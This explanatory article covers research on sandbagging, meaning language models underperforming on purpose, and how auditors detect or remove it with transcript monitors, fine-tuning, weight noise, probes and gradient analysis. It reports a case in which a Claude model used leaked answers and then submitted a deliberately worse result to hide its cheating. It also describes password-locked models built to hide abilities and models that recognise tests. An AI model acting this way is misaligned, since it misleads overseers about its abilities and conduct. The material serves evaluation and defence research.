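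A possible case from April 2026 involves Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes a task in which the model got access to the correct answers and used them to build unfairly accurate prediction models. To look less suspicious, it then submitted one with an error of 0.89 instead of nearly zero. This was a deliberately worse result, but the better one would have come from cheating, so the case shows the model hiding that it cheated rather than hiding an ability.

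Anthropic also searched for sandbagging more systematically. A second Claude model graded 1,000 evaluation transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy, according to *Sandbagging*, another page of the same summary. Of these, 597 were on biology and came from a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, so such refusals would not explain poor performance. This kind of review can detect underperformance only if the transcripts show signs of it.

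### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested how well a blue team could identify which of five models prepared by a red team were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, trained to answer like a Llama model with 8 billion parameters unless the input contained a hidden password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on computer-security challenges. The passwords made it possible to verify the hidden ability, which had to raise a model's score by at least 10 percentage points on some task.

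The other three models did not sandbag, but two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 hours in which it could train them. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, broadly | 25% | 96% |
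| Oak | Yes, on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly at first and two in the end, fewer than expected from coin tosses. The figures may exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for every sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for every other model. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate for any method.

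Yew's size created misleading expectations. It was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model but performed like a small one. The blue team had the original small model for comparison and knew that model was harmless, but still found Yew's repeated mistakes suspicious.

Reading transcripts had worked better in an easier practice game and in Jang and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, a monitoring model that saw only the final code and a short justification reliably distinguished the underperforming model from smaller Qwen models with similar scores. Those underperformers reasoned explicitly about doing badly, whereas the red team had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, based largely on tests with explicit instructions, that Astra can also sandbag undetected when testers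 push it to.

Asking a model directly is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama falsely admitted to sandbagging in three answers, and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama did so in six. Three other ordinary models correctly denied it every time.

### Fine-tuning to recover hidden ability

The most successful method in the game was to train the suspect model briefly on a correct example. For each task, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, then measured its accuracy on the remaining problems. One transcript can teach very little about chemistry or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

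Training improved Cedar so much that it scored higher than it had with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that training raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so the gain from training overstates how much a model was hiding.

Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved after fine-tuning too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the ordinary small Llama gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. An example can teach a model the expected format or lead it to work step by step. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, and choosing the best of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when the model has not improved. Fine-tuning is therefore better for removing sandbagging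 than for proving it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers mainly for removal.

Training meant to recover hidden ability also has to cover the right task. Training Cedar on one science problem raised its score on the security challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on those challenges. Training either model to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden ability.

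Jang and colleagues' models recovered quickly as well, including the ones that had resisted reinforcement learning. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from 80 to 98 per cent after 10 steps of training on good examples. In programming, examples from a smaller model were enough, as long as the researchers kept only the good ones. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on examples doesn't depend on the model trying the right behaviour first.

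For harder tasks, nobody may be able to supply or check a correct example. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested this case on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with supervisors that could not fully verify the answers. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovered the ability of models trained to sandbag. The news site The Decoder notes that the tasks were short and that the approach works only if the model cannot tell training from deployment. All of these models had learned to underperform through narrow training, which may be easier to undo than a strategy a model developed by itself.

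### Adding noise to the weights

Another method adds small random changes to a model's parameters. Such noise normally makes a model worse. If a model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the mechanism that suppresses its ability before it damages the ability itself, so the score rises for a while. Researchers summarise the effect with an improvement ratio,

$$\xi = \frac{\max_\sigma \text{accuracy}(\sigma)}{\text{accuracy}(0)}$$

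where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. A model that scores 40 per cent normally and 50 per cent at the best noise level has a ratio of 1.25.

Jang and colleagues saw the expected pattern at moderate noise levels, where their programming model improved on problems with the import and got worse on those without it. In Taylor and colleagues' analysis after the game, the effect was small, with an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't, and standard deviations of about 0.1. The averages differ by more than chance would explain, but the ranges overlap so much that a single ratio is weak evidence of sandbagging. Taking the maximum over many noise levels also pushes the ratio above 1 even when noise has no real benefit. Models that had only been told to sandbag showed ratios of about 2, so early success with such models may have made the method look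 better than it is.

### Probes on hidden states

The blue team also used probes, which are linear readouts of a model's hidden states. It trained them on simple true and false statements that each model made while pretending to be honest or dishonest, then applied the probes to the evaluation answers. If a model internally represents its wrong answers as dishonest, the probe should give those answers a high dishonesty score.

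The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks. The scores fell when researchers supplied the password, even among questions with the same result, so the probes were not just detecting mistakes. If the blue team had trusted this evidence, it would have caught Cedar without any training. But it had no good way to check the probes, which also responded to harmless double negatives and failed on Oak. Probes that Taylor and colleagues later trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the original ones.

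In its survey of the field, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports the same difficulty more widely: probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead scores groups of prompts for hidden changes in a model's behaviour. One test case was a Gemma 2 model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless a trigger is present. A high score can help an auditor choose which prompts to investigate, but it doesn't establish intent. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, prompts that disclosed automatic grading scored highest. The paper cautions that this may be only because training had concentrated on such prompts.

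Comparing a model's performance in settings with different stakes avoids some of these problems, because it directly tests whether performance depends on consequences. It also needs no access to the parameters. However, the comparison works only if the model treats the stated stakes as real, and Apollo's figures suggest that current models often identify prompts as possible tests. A model that treats every setting as a test will perform the same in all of them, whether or not it is honest.

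### Whether gradient conflict could help

Researchers could use gradients to find a trade-off between present and later tokens because they could write down both losses. To apply the same method to sandbagging, we would need a loss for the hidden goal. Suppose that goal is to answer wrongly. On a question with two options, let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the right one, computed from a score $z$ by $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The task loss is $-\log p$, and the loss for the hidden goal is $-\log(1-p)$. Their gradients with respect to $z$ are $p-1$ and $p$.

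| Model | $p$ | Task gradient | Hidden-goal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and honest | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Able but sandbagging | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Honest but mistaken | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The gradients have opposite signs in every row, so their cosine is −1 for both the honest model and the sandbagger. Being right conflicts with being wrong whether or not the model underperforms deliberately. The gradients' lengths depend only on $p$, so they are also identical for the sandbagger and the model that made an honest mistake.

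For a more realistic goal, we would also have to know which outcome the model prefers, how it believes its score affects that outcome, and how much accuracy it would give up. For instance, a model that wants to score below 50 per cent has no reason to answer wrongly when it expects to score 30. If we knew all this, we would have little need for the gradients to decide whether the model had a motive to sandbag.

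The future-loss gradient changes a model's parameters during training, so its size and direction help explain why the model prepares for later tokens. But a hidden goal contributes no gradient of its own and can influence training only through what the model writes. In exploration hacking, when every attempt fails, the reward gradient is zero and its cosine with any other gradient is undefined, just as it would be for a model that can't do the task.

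Gradients may be more useful for testing whether a model can do better. Researchers can define the loss on correct answers for both high-stakes and low-stakes prompts. They could then take a small training step on the low-stakes prompts and see whether it improves the high-stakes answers, or measure how short a step restores the missing performance. Fine-tuning on a single example is a longer version of this test, and the improvements in Baobab and the small Llama suggest that a gradient version would also produce false positives.

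No one appears to have published a gradient-conflict test for sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) comes closest to specifying the goal that sandbagging serves. It models an agent that repeatedly chooses between options and must balance performance against its own survival, so deliberately underperforming can be its best policy. The paper uses this model to derive a statistical test that requires only the agent's choices. The researchers could specify the agent's goal because they had designed the agent, but a language model's goal is unknown.
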